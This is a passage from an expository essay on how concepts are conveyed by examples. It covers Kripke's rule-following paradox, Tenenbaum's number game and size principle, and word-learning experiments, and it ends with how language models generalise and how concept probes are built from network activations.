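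The catoblepas experiment is only indirect evidence about pointing, because the participants learned the word from a paragraph and not from samples. A study by Tobia, Newman and Knobe bears more directly on what "the same kind" means. When deciding whether something belonged to a natural kind, their participants relied more on superficial properties in a legal context and more on underlying structure in a scientific one. The study used agree-or-disagree questions, which Devitt and Porter consider an imperfect test. If the result holds up, two people can share a word and all its samples and still disagree about a new case because one is judging it in a legal context and the other in a scientific one.

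## Whether anything settles which rule the examples follow

So far, we have assumed that a teacher who points at a tiger knows which concept to convey, and that the hearer has to work it out. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out an argument about the plus sign that challenges this assumption. If the argument succeeds, nothing makes it true that the teacher means one concept rather than another. Kripke drew it from Wittgenstein's later work and presented it in the voice of an imaginary sceptic, without endorsing it.

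The sceptic's example is addition. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. The sceptic says that they should have answered 5, because in the past they used "+" for a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever worked out has the same answer under both rules. If the person has added larger numbers, the sceptic can choose a larger threshold, because there are always numbers a person has never added. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also the right answer to "68 + 57" if "+" stands for addition, and the sceptic wants to know what makes it stand for that.

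The argument also applies outside arithmetic. Kripke defines a *tabair* as a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. People who have never discussed the furniture there have used "table" just as they would have if it meant *tabair*. Like "grue", this odd alternative fits every case so far, but Goodman asked which predictions those cases support, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what a person meant.

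Kripke's remark about an omniscient God implies that the doubt is about whether any fact settles what the speaker meant, not about whether anyone knows it. The speaker may recall every past use of "+" perfectly and cite any fact about their behaviour or mind. If none of these facts makes it true that they meant plus, the sceptic concludes that nothing does. He starts with the past only because his present words must mean something while he states the challenge. Once the argument about the past succeeds, he can apply it to the present too.

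The fact he asks for must meet two conditions. Under the *extensionality condition*, it must select the right extension, so that 125 and not 5 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. Under the *normativity condition*, it must show why the speaker is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing.

Philosophers generally accept the first condition but disagree about the second. On a strong reading, meaning something by a word obliges the speaker to use it in certain ways. On a weaker reading, what speakers mean must guide them and give them a reason for their answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* record that Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that he had meant only a hypothetical "should": if you want to keep to your earlier meaning, you should say 125.

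### A general instruction

The natural reply is that nobody learns addition by memorising sums. We learn a general method, which covers 68 + 57 even if we never practised that sum. For instance, we can count out 68 marbles and 57 marbles, push the two heaps together and count them all.

The sceptic now asks what the speaker meant by "count". Perhaps they meant *quount*. Quounting a heap gives the same number as counting it, unless the heap was made by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. The quount is then 5. The speaker has never counted such a heap, so their past use of "count" fits this meaning too. If they explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule. The result is Wittgenstein's paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

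A mental picture of a green square does no better for "green", since it leaves the respect as open as pointing does.

The philosopher John McDowell replies that the regress depends on the mistaken assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. If every rule needed a second rule to interpret it, nobody could follow any rule, so there must be a way of understanding a rule that is not an interpretation. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what such understanding consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) answers a similar argument by Barry Stroud by pointing out that, even if the sceptic's picture of the mind is confused, we can still ask what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect.

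A teacher cannot answer the sceptic by stating the rule along with the examples, because the pupil learned the words in the rule from a finite number of examples too.

### What the speaker would have said

Kripke gives far more space to the idea that meaning depends on a speaker's *dispositions*, or what they would say if someone asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. A person may likewise be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 long before anyone asks. On the simplest version of this theory, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This rules out the possibility that the person meant quus, since they would not have answered 5.

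But the sceptic can choose a better rival, *skaddition*, which agrees with addition for all pairs of numbers small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Those other pairs exist because some numerals are too long to read in a lifetime. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, imagines numerals in 10-point type that run from one end of the Great Wall of China to the other. Everything the speaker would ever say fits both functions, so their dispositions do not determine that they mean addition.

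Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same sense, a person might be disposed to give the sum of numbers they will never reach.

Paul Boghossian pointed out that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical make-up it has here, but to imagine a person adding the largest numbers, we may have to give them a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not show that the actual person has the potential to become world champion.

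Kripke had already considered idealising the speaker in this way, and he thought it failed under either description of the ideal conditions. If the description mentions only physical changes, such as extra brain matter and a longer life, nobody knows what the speaker would say. They might go mad, or start to answer with quus. If it includes the ability to carry out their intentions about "+", the speaker would give the sum only if they already intended addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

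Yamada instead accepts that we can follow the addition rule only for fairly small numbers. He says this doesn't mean we fail to understand the rule, because understanding a rule does not require being able to follow every instance of it. This is a sensible point about following rules, but it is an incomplete answer to the sceptic, because he assumes that the rule we understand is addition and not skaddition.

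People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets the sum wrong. But if Smith means whatever function matches Smith's answers, then Smith means *addition without carrying*, and 28 is correct.

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only some dispositions count towards what a person means. On this view, Jones means addition if, in normal situations, she nearly always answers with the sum, and the share of other answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. This would explain why a tired person's wrong answer counts as a mistake. It seems less able to explain why Smith, who forgets to carry even when wide awake, is making mistakes.

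Reiland's *Rule-Following II* (2024), a survey of recent work on the paradox, describes two further objections to Warren. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that the list of normal conditions would have to rule out the possibility that Jones means some quus-like function and keeps answering wrongly, and it is hard to see how the list could do that without mentioning what she means. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions a speaker has when clear-headed should settle the meaning, since she has other dispositions too. Reiland thinks this question may be why errors looked like a problem for the theory in the first place.

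Yamada argues instead that a disposition need not be a disposition to get things right. Someone who follows the rule "take a pill every six hours" will take one every five hours if their watch runs fast. They are disposed to take a pill when it *seems* to them that six hours have passed, which explains both the rule they follow and their error. He admits that this simple version is inadequate. It deals well with mistakes about the circumstances, but it doesn't explain why Smith, who reads both numbers correctly, miscalculates.

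Henry Jackman suggests that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie the meaning of each word to one disposition. If all of a speaker's dispositions count together, Smith's habit of writing 28 might matter less than a readiness to withdraw that answer after counting two heaps of 19 marbles. We would in fact look for that readiness to find out whether Smith meant addition. But even all of a speaker's dispositions together are finite, so they don't obviously exclude skaddition.

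Kripke's main objection was that a disposition is a fact about what I *will* say, while the sceptic wanted a fact about what I *should* say. Yamada finds this puzzling. Someone who makes a rule of checking the alarm clock before bed and forgets one night has failed to follow their rule but may have done nothing wrong. What counts as conforming is part of the rule itself, so a theory of what it takes to follow the rule doesn't need to explain it.

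Reiland is more sympathetic to Kripke, but thinks the objection applies to language and not to every kind of thought. We use words intentionally, so what we mean has to guide us, and a disposition that simply produces an answer does not guide us. But when a person's visual system represents something as a table, the person is not doing anything intentional and needs no guidance. A dispositional theory might therefore be true of basic mental representation even if it fails for words. It would still have to deal with very large numbers and with errors.

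If dispositions settle what people mean, a teacher who shows only a male tiger can still mean *tiger*, because the teacher would also call a tigress a tiger and would not call a striped shirt one. The pupil can find this out by asking, as Carnap's linguist did with Karl. But if two concepts differ only in cases where the teacher would have nothing to say, nothing settles which of them the teacher means.

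### The simplest rule

Plus is a simpler function than quus, but that alone does not answer the sceptic's doubt that people mean plus. We use simplicity to choose between hypotheses when we do not know the facts, whereas the sceptic claims that there is no fact about which function people mean. People also know what they mean by "+" without looking for the simplest explanation of their past answers.

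David Lewis held that simplicity is part of what *makes* it true that someone means plus. He called this the naive solution. Adding is going on in the same way as before when the numbers get big, and quadding is doing something different, so a person with no special intention to switch means addition. Lewis supported this with his theory of natural properties. Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness for physical properties also applies to mathematical functions. Carla Merino-Rajme objects that facts about naturalness cannot guide a speaker who has no access to them. Reiland agrees, but thinks Lewis was mainly trying to explain the content of thoughts, in which case the objection doesn't apply to his view.

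In a 2023 book, James Shaw kept the naive solution without the metaphysics. He holds that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of our clearly good uses of "+". He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses. This fits how we usually interpret examples, and it makes the right answer to 68 + 57 depend on a familiar kind of regularity.

However, some ordinary rules are rather like quus. Suppose a teacher explains "leap year" by listing 2016, 2020 and 2024. The most regular way to continue is to add four each time, which makes 2100 a leap year. But in the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends in two zeros is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2100 is not one. The teacher may well mean the calendar's rule. A defender of the naive solution can say that the calendar's written rule, and the years to which people have applied it, outweigh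 the regularity of three examples. That is plausible, but then regularity settles only what the other evidence leaves open. If a teacher gave only examples, regularity would settle a great deal, and would sometimes select a rule the teacher didn't intend.

### A state that nothing else explains

Perhaps meaning plus is a state of its own kind that can't be described in more basic terms. On this view, now called *primitivism* or non-reductionism, the sceptic is wrong to expect that some other kind of fact must make it true that a person means plus. The state meets the extensionality condition directly, since a person in this state means addition and not quus.

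Kripke conceded that this might be irrefutable, but called it "desperate". He could not see how a finite state of a finite mind or brain could contain the right answers for infinitely many sums. He also could not see how people know they are in such a state, since it has no particular feeling by which they could recognise it.

Those are good questions, but they do not show that no such state exists. Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic assumes without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. Tyler Burge, whose view Reiland discusses, treats representation as a basic notion of psychology that needs no reduction. He adds that evolution gave us our most basic capacities for it. On this view, we represent bodies, and not some quus-like alternative, because natural selection favoured minds that do so. The dispute about what the frog's detector stands for suggests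 that selection may not always determine so definitely what a state represents.

Boghossian and Crispin Wright have since raised a new puzzle, which arises even if people have states with definite contents. Suppose I intend to answer every email as soon as I receive it.

1. I notice that I have just received an email.
2. To get from my general intention to "answer this one", I have to draw an inference.
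3. To draw an inference is itself to follow a rule, such as "from *if C, do A* and *C*, conclude *do A*".
4. To apply that rule to this case, I need a further inference, and so on without end.

Miller denies that step 2 involves any inference. A person with the right training goes straight from the rule to the action. Reiland thinks this makes the step look like mere cause and effect, when we take the intention and the new email to *support* answering. He prefers to reject step 3. People can reason well without consulting a rule of reasoning, so the regress need not start.

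Hannah Ginsborg proposes a compromise between primitivism and dispositions. A child who has learned to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is disposed to say "10" next and takes "10" to be appropriate after what came before, without needing to have a rule in mind first. She treats only this sense of appropriateness as primitive. The sceptic can ask whether the child takes "10" to be correct or *quorrect*, which is the same as correct until some future date. Reiland also objects that people can misuse words on purpose. Someone who calls a table an "artwork" to deceive a buyer uses the word with its usual meaning, although they are not disposed to find that use appropriate.

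According to primitivism, there is a fact about what a teacher who gives only examples means, but the examples do not create that fact. They prompt the pupil to get into the same state as the teacher, and something else has to explain why they usually succeed. Miller's explanation is that human beings share ways of responding to training, which make success almost certain. This explanation does not cover a learner who lacks those ways of responding.

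### Agreement and correction

The sceptic's conclusion cannot be right as it stands, because if no words meant anything, neither would the words he uses to state it. Kripke calls the conclusion "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he offers a *sceptical solution*, which accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wanted but denies that our talk about meaning ever depended on one.

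The solution replaces the question of what makes "Jones means addition by '+'" true with the question of when we may say it. We may say it if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if Jones's mistakes look like attempts at the same procedure. If Jones answered 5 to 68 + 57, we would stop saying it. Talking this way is useful because it helps us decide whom to rely on. When a customer asks a grocer for five red apples, each needs the other to count the same way.

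A person who had lived alone since birth could not have this check. Whatever seemed right to them would be right, so there would be no difference between following a rule and only thinking they were following it. In a community, other people can correct a speaker, so the speaker can think they are following a rule and be wrong.

Blackburn objects that the same difficulties arise for the whole community. Its dispositions are finite too, so its members might all be using skaddition, and whatever seems right to all of them will be right. Kripke could answer that he offers the community's agreement only as the condition for saying that Jones means addition, not as the missing fact. This avoids the objection about finite dispositions, but Kripke would have to give up on finding any standard by which the whole community could be wrong.

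The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more damaging objection. Suppose that sentences about meaning do something other than state facts. There must still be right and wrong occasions for using them. We can then ask what makes these occasions the right ones, rather than some quus-like alternative that has matched them so far. If something does, there are facts of the kind that the solution denies; otherwise, sentences about meaning have no definite use either.

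George Wilson thinks the sceptic's argument refutes only one account of facts about meaning, in which speakers attach a word to a standard that settles every future use in advance. He thinks there may still be facts about meaning that people settle over time as they use the word. Miller argues that Wilson's view still faces the sceptic's original challenge.

If the sceptical solution is correct, teaching by example works only as part of a longer process. A child who has seen a few fish calls a dolphin "fish", an adult objects, and the child adjusts. We say that the child has the concept once the child rarely needs correcting. If a teacher gives a pupil some examples and leaves, the pupil cannot tell what is right from what seems right, unless the pupil can join other people who use the word.

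Reiland suggests dividing the problem between the community and the individual. When I say "table", the word gets its meaning from the public language I have learned. The rules of that language determine which uses are correct, and my own grasp of the language, which may be faulty, guides me. So no single state in my head has to both set the standard for correct use and guide me. The sceptic can still ask what gives the public words their meanings. Reiland traces these back to the contents of people's thoughts, where he thinks the demand for guidance no longer applies. This seems the most promising approach, because it allows for the many people who talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart. It still needs a theory of what thoughts are about, and that theory must meet the extensionality condition like any other.

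None of these answers relies on past uses alone. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply the argument to language models, whose finite training data correspond to the speaker's past use. They conclude that correct answers on a benchmark do not establish which rule a model has learned. To test abstraction, they propose asking a model to turn one word problem into a general formula and apply it to new numbers. To test recursion, they propose asking it to repeat a fixed procedure on longer and longer inputs. On the recursion test, Qwen3-32B, a small model by current standards, fell from 90% correct sums at five digits to 39% at 35. Such tests can rule out particular quus-like rules, but they are finite too, so Kripke's sceptic could raise the same doubt about a model that passed them all.

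## How the choice of examples changes the concept conveyed

People favour some of the rules that fit a set of examples over others, and a few more examples can change which rule they favour. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with the *number game*. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a simple rule. Players see one or more numbers that the program accepts and judge how likely it is to accept others.

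Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, reports the ratings that eight people gave to 30 test numbers.

- After **16** alone, most numbers got fairly similar ratings. Numbers that resemble 16 in their arithmetic or their size did slightly better, so 8 came above 9, and 17 above 87.
- After **16, 8, 2, 64**, the other powers of two got ratings near 1, and everything else got ratings near 0.
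- After **16, 23, 19, 20**, ratings were high for numbers close to the examples and fell below one half about two or three steps beyond the smallest and largest.

All three sets contain 16, but people drew different conclusions from each set about which other numbers belong with it. The examples alone did not determine these conclusions. *Even number* and *power of two* both fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, but people still rejected 10.

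### The size principle

Tenenbaum's explanation starts with the assumption that each example is an independent random draw, with repeats allowed, from the |h| members of a concept h.

1. Each member has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up on any one draw.
2. A particular sequence of n members therefore has a probability of (1/|h|)^n.
3. A sequence that includes a non-member has a probability of zero.

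Hence, if X stands for the n examples,

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

According to the *size principle*, smaller concepts that fit the examples make them more probable than larger ones do, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. After 16 alone, the advantage of the six powers of two from 2 to 64 over the 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 is 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1.

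| Concept | Members | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64, compared with powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| even numbers up to 100 | 50 | about 1/4,800 |
| powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 |
| powers of two except 32 | 5 | about 2 |
| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | about 5 |

These examples change the odds between the two concepts even though they fit both, whereas the emeralds left the odds between *green* and *grue* unchanged. The size principle also eases the difficulty Gold found with nested concepts. Every tiger is consistent with the guess that "tiger" means *dangerous animal*, but a long run of tigers without a single crocodile makes that guess improbable.

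The bottom half of the table shows what the size principle cannot do. The examples favour "powers of two except 32" over the powers of two by about 2 to 1, and favour the four examples by themselves even more. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, a learner who gave every possible concept the same starting weight would always prefer the concept that contains the examples and nothing else. Only the prior, the weight a concept has before any examples, keeps the learner from these conclusions. (More draws would help with 32. If the program accepts all six powers, the chance that 32 has not come up after 20 draws is under 3%.)

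Tenenbaum's model gives "powers of two except 32" no weight at all, because it is not in the hypothesis class. The class has 5,083 concepts: 33 mathematical ones, such as primes, squares, multiples of small numbers and numbers with the same last digit, and all 5,050 unbroken intervals between 1 and 100. Each group gets half of the prior weight. To judge a new number y, the model adds up the weights, after the examples, of all the concepts that contain it:

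P(y belongs | X) = the sum of P(h | X) over every h that contains y.

This averaging explains why people's ratings were sometimes all-or-nothing and sometimes gradual. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all the weight is on one concept. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the weight is spread over many intervals. The interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so the smaller one is only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4, times as likely. The total weight of the intervals containing y therefore falls gradually as y moves away from the examples. The weight is also spread out after a single example. In the Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, after 16 alone, powers of four have 33% of the weight, powers of two 16%, squares and numbers ending in 6 10% each, and even numbers 2%.

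Tenenbaum's model accounts for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. It accounts for 74% without the size principle, and 47% if it uses only the single most likely concept instead of averaging. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a neural network trained first on 100,000 games generated with Tenenbaum's model and then on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers, to find out what the original model leaves out. The hybrid predicts people's behaviour more accurately than the original.

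### One Dalmatian or three

Familiar mathematical rules can supply the prior for number concepts. A child learning words needs another source, and psychologists have identified several biases that could provide one.

- The *whole-object bias* leads children to take a new word as a name for a whole object. Three-year-olds in a 1988 experiment did this even when the object had a conspicuous part.
- The *taxonomic bias* leads them to extend the word to things of the same kind. Three-year-olds who learned a new word for a German shepherd applied it to a poodle, not to a bone.
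- The *shape bias* leads them to extend it to things of the same shape. Two-year-olds preferred a match in shape to a match in texture, size or colour.

The whole-object bias rules out Quine's undetached parts, and the taxonomic bias rules out *spotted thing*. Neither bias determines whether a word means *Dalmatian*, *dog* or *animal*. Some psychologists have proposed that children also prefer the middle level, *dog*. But a child who always followed that preference would never learn "Dalmatian" or "animal", just as a child who always went by shape would never learn "wood".

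Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether more examples could show which level of category a word refers to. They told 22 students that a puppet called Mr. Frog spoke another language, showed them one or three pictures with a label such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. They then ran a similar experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, using real toys and replacing the Dalmatians with terriers. The table shows how often people extended the word to other objects. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles.

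| What carried the label | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Apart from names for that individual dog, every concept that fits one Dalmatian also fits three, so the two extra Dalmatians did not rule out *dog* or *animal*. Yet adults who saw all three almost stopped applying the word to other dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *suspicious coincidence* effect, because it would be odd for three randomly chosen dogs all to be Dalmatians. Hearing the word more often does not explain the effect, since the children in this experiment heard it three times whether they saw one toy or three.

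In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues challenged the result. They showed the pictures one at a time, for a second each, and found that people generalised slightly *more* broadly from three Dalmatians than from one. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 people each to find out why the results differed, and reproduced both. When people saw the single examples before the sets of three, they generalised more narrowly from three, by between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, whether the pictures appeared together or in turn. When the sets of three came first, the difference was between 0.02 and −0.43. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three Dalmatians do not treat a single one shown later as their only evidence.

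So the order of the trials accounts for the reversal, but timing matters too. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the same data and found that people generalised more broadly when the pictures came one at a time, however many there were. Under Tenenbaum's model, this timing should make no difference. Caplan also notes that Spencer's group found no further narrowing from three examples to six, although the size principle predicts a much larger effect. Caplan proposes that learners build a meaning out of the features they notice. When three Dalmatians are side by side, their spots register three times and become part of the meaning. A learner who sees them one at a time forms a meaning from the first and has little reason to change it as long as the later ones fit it.

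Other results also fit the size principle poorly. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell found that adults who met a word on separate occasions still preferred the meaning *dog* after five Dalmatians. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) replicated the narrowing from one example to three in children, but the effect was weaker in those who knew more about the categories, and it disappeared when the experimenters kept emphasising the new words. The narrowing is therefore real, at least for examples that people can compare, but the evidence does not support the exponential law that the model uses to explain it.

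### Who chose the examples

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept, which psychologists call *strong sampling*. In *weak sampling*, someone might instead draw numbers at random from 1 to 100 and report whether the program accepts each one. The number 16 then has a 1-in-100 chance of being drawn, whatever the concept is. Every concept that fits the examples gives them the same probability, so the examples eliminate concepts that don't fit but don't favor smaller concepts over larger ones.

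A helpful teacher does not draw at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who favours examples that will lead the learner to the right concept, and a learner who knows this. With d for the examples,

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α and P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h),

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks without regard to the learner.

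The zoo example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the hearer is considering only two concepts, *tiger* and *male tiger*, finds them equally likely at first, and knows that half of all tigers are male. The hearer then sees one male tiger labeled "tiger".

| How the hearer thinks the example came about | Chance that the word means *male tiger* |
|---|---|
| a random animal, which the speaker then labelled | 1/2 |
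| a random draw from the things the word applies to | 2/3 |
| a helpful teacher's choice, with α = 1 | 3/4 |

The last figure takes a few steps to derive. A hearer who only rules out concepts that don't fit the example would be sure of *tiger* after seeing a tigress, but undecided after seeing a male. A teacher who means *tiger* and expects such a hearer will therefore show a tigress two times in three and a male one time in three. A teacher who means *male tiger* has to show a male. After a male, the odds are therefore 1 to 1/3 in favour of *male tiger*, a chance of 3/4. If the teacher expects the hearer to reason this way, and the hearer takes that into account, the chance rises to 5/6. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 7/8, and so on.

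A hearer can misinterpret an example by assuming the speaker had more choice than they did. If the only tiger on show at the zoo is male, the adult could not have pointed at a tigress, so the tiger's sex is no evidence of whether the word applies only to males.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested for this sensitivity in a second study. Everyone saw three examples from the same narrow category. For some people, a teacher who knew the word picked all three, while others picked two themselves and learned that they had guessed right. People generalised more narrowly from the teacher's examples, by about 1.5 standard deviations, but with only 14 adults the margin of error ran from almost zero to 3. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times. The first, online with 195 people, found a difference of 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance.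 Across all five experiments the effect appeared, but it was smaller than in the original. People seem to take some account of who chose the examples, though much less reliably than the ideal learner would.

### What non-examples add

Instances can make a broad concept improbable, but a single non-instance can rule it out. If the players who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 also learned that the program rejects 10, they could rule out *even number* without assuming anything about how the examples were chosen.

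Contrast also seems to teach a child the word "Dalmatian" better than repetition does. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences*, taught new words to 32 children aged three to five over a series of separate encounters. The children settled on narrow meanings only when they were learning words that contrasted at that level, such as names for two breeds of dog. Otherwise they strongly preferred *dog*, even if they had only heard the word used for Dalmatians. In a second experiment, some children reached the narrow meaning after the hint "It's a kind of dog." Choe and Papafragou (2023), in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, likewise explain narrow meanings by what the learner thinks the speaker is trying to convey.

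How much a non-example adds depends on which rival concepts it rules out. If someone is learning the interval from 16 to 23, telling them that 24 is outside it rules out every interval that reaches 24 or higher, while telling them that 90 is outside still allows 16 to 89. Telling the hearer at the zoo that a teapot is not a tiger rules out none of the meanings they were considering.

Learners who can ask questions must find the useful cases themselves, and the psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960 that many do not. He told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, learn whether each fitted, and announce the rule when they felt sure. The rule was *any increasing sequence*. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 eventually did.

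Someone who suspects the rule is *numbers going up by two* and tries 8-10-12 will hear "yes", but they would also hear "yes" if the rule were *any increasing sequence*. The useful test is a triple that their suspected rule excludes, such as 1-2-3. If the answer is "yes", the rule is broader than they thought. Wason's participants did better if they proposed more triples that conflicted with their current guess.

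Psychologists often describe the failure as *confirmation bias*, but *Failing to Falsify* notes that later work questioned this description. Testing cases one expects to fit is a poor strategy only when the guess is too narrow. Someone who guesses *any increasing sequence* when the rule is *going up by two* can try 1-2-5, expect a "yes", and learn from the "no" that the guess is wrong.

Wason's opening example, 2-4-6, also encouraged the mistake. Of the 161,700 increasing triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, only 96 go up by two each time. Drawing at random from the triples that fit Wason's rule would produce one of these about once in 1,700 draws, and a helpful teacher would hardly ever choose one to illustrate the rule. Participants who assumed that the example was drawn at random or chosen to be helpful therefore had good reason to start with a narrow rule, and their error was in how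 they tested it.

### The fewest examples that are enough

A teacher who knows both the concept and the learner's hypothesis class can choose the smallest set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The class's *teaching dimension* is the size of that set for the concept that needs the most examples.

A teacher needs four examples to single out one interval of whole numbers from all the others. To teach 16 to 23, the teacher gives 16 and 23 as instances and 15 and 24 as non-instances. Each of the four is necessary. Without 15, the interval from 15 to 23 would also fit, and without 16, so would 17 to 23. An interval with 80 members also takes four examples. Instances alone are not enough, because every larger interval that contains them would also fit.

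The conjunctions from the earlier animal example work in a similar way. To teach *striped and dangerous* when animals can also differ in being furry and male, the teacher shows:

1. a striped, dangerous, furry male, as an instance;
2. a striped, dangerous female without fur, as an instance;
3. a dangerous animal without stripes, as a non-instance;
4. a striped, harmless animal, as a non-instance.

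The two instances share only stripes and danger, so no conjunction that mentions fur or sex fits both. The non-instances show that stripes and danger are both necessary. With ten attributes, 11 well-chosen examples are enough to identify any conjunction. The formula for random examples gave 140, and that was only for learning a concept that is probably approximately correct.

The teacher can use so few examples only because the learner considers a restricted class of concepts. If the learner considers every possible concept, the teacher has to label all 1,024 kinds of object. The teacher must also be right about which concepts the learner is considering. A learner who thinks the answer might be "16 to 23 except 19" needs a fifth example.

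### How language models generalise from a few examples

Language models also have to infer a concept when a user gives them a few examples to continue. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, on the number game and on a version about cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston are all US cities, for example, but most people would guess that the concept is *Texas cities*. Without further help, the models showed no clear tendency to favour the smallest concept that fitted the examples, and in most cases they did no better than random answers. Their main error was answering "yes" too often. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24% for people.

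GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly which numbers had which properties, so a lack of arithmetic knowledge does not explain the result above. When the prompt listed each number's properties, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, its answers closely matched people's. The list gave the model the properties that might matter, which is part of what pointing to examples leaves unspecified.

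Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the opposite fault in OpenAI's o1-mini. After a single example, it accepted little besides that number, though it found rules after two or three. A variant of Tenenbaum's model with no prior best matched o1-mini's answers. This variant picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable, which for a single example is the number by itself, as the table of likelihoods showed. The full model best matched people's answers.

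Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems do. But they show that two learners can fail on the same examples in opposite ways, one by accepting nearly everything and the other by accepting nearly nothing new.

Newer work gives models Wason's task, in which they choose their own tests. *Failing to Falsify* mentions an earlier, small benchmark on which no model succeeded more than 26% of the time, and aims to measure and reduce confirmation bias in models on a larger scale. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) replaces the number rules with hidden properties of word meanings. The hidden property is always broader than the one the opening example suggests, so a model that tests only triples it expects to fit will get "yes" every time and never find its mistake.

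## How a concept probe is built from example sets

A concept probe is a far simpler learner than a child or a language model. It is usually a linear classifier, and its only input is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from each example.

### Activations

A neural network processes an input in stages called *layers*. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes one number, its *activation*, from the numbers in the layer before it. A layer with d units turns a picture into a list of d numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Each picture of a horse or a teapot gives one point in this space.

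Some layers have a few hundred dimensions and others have many more. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and up to 1,049,600 for the last layer of some recent models.

Concept probes rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that points further along the direction show more of the concept. This holds for some concepts but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews, but other studies found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

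### Two recipes for a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. A researcher who wants to find the concept *striped* in a trained network takes four steps.

1. Collect positive examples P, such as photographs of striped things. Some of the original experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Collect a comparison set N, usually of random pictures.
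3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Find a direction that leads from the comparison points towards the positive points.

The network does not change during this procedure, and *striped* need not be one of the labels it learned in training.

One recipe for the last step is to train a linear classifier. It gives a picture with activations a the score w·a + b, where w·a stands for w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d. Logistic regression, a common choice, looks for the w and b that minimise

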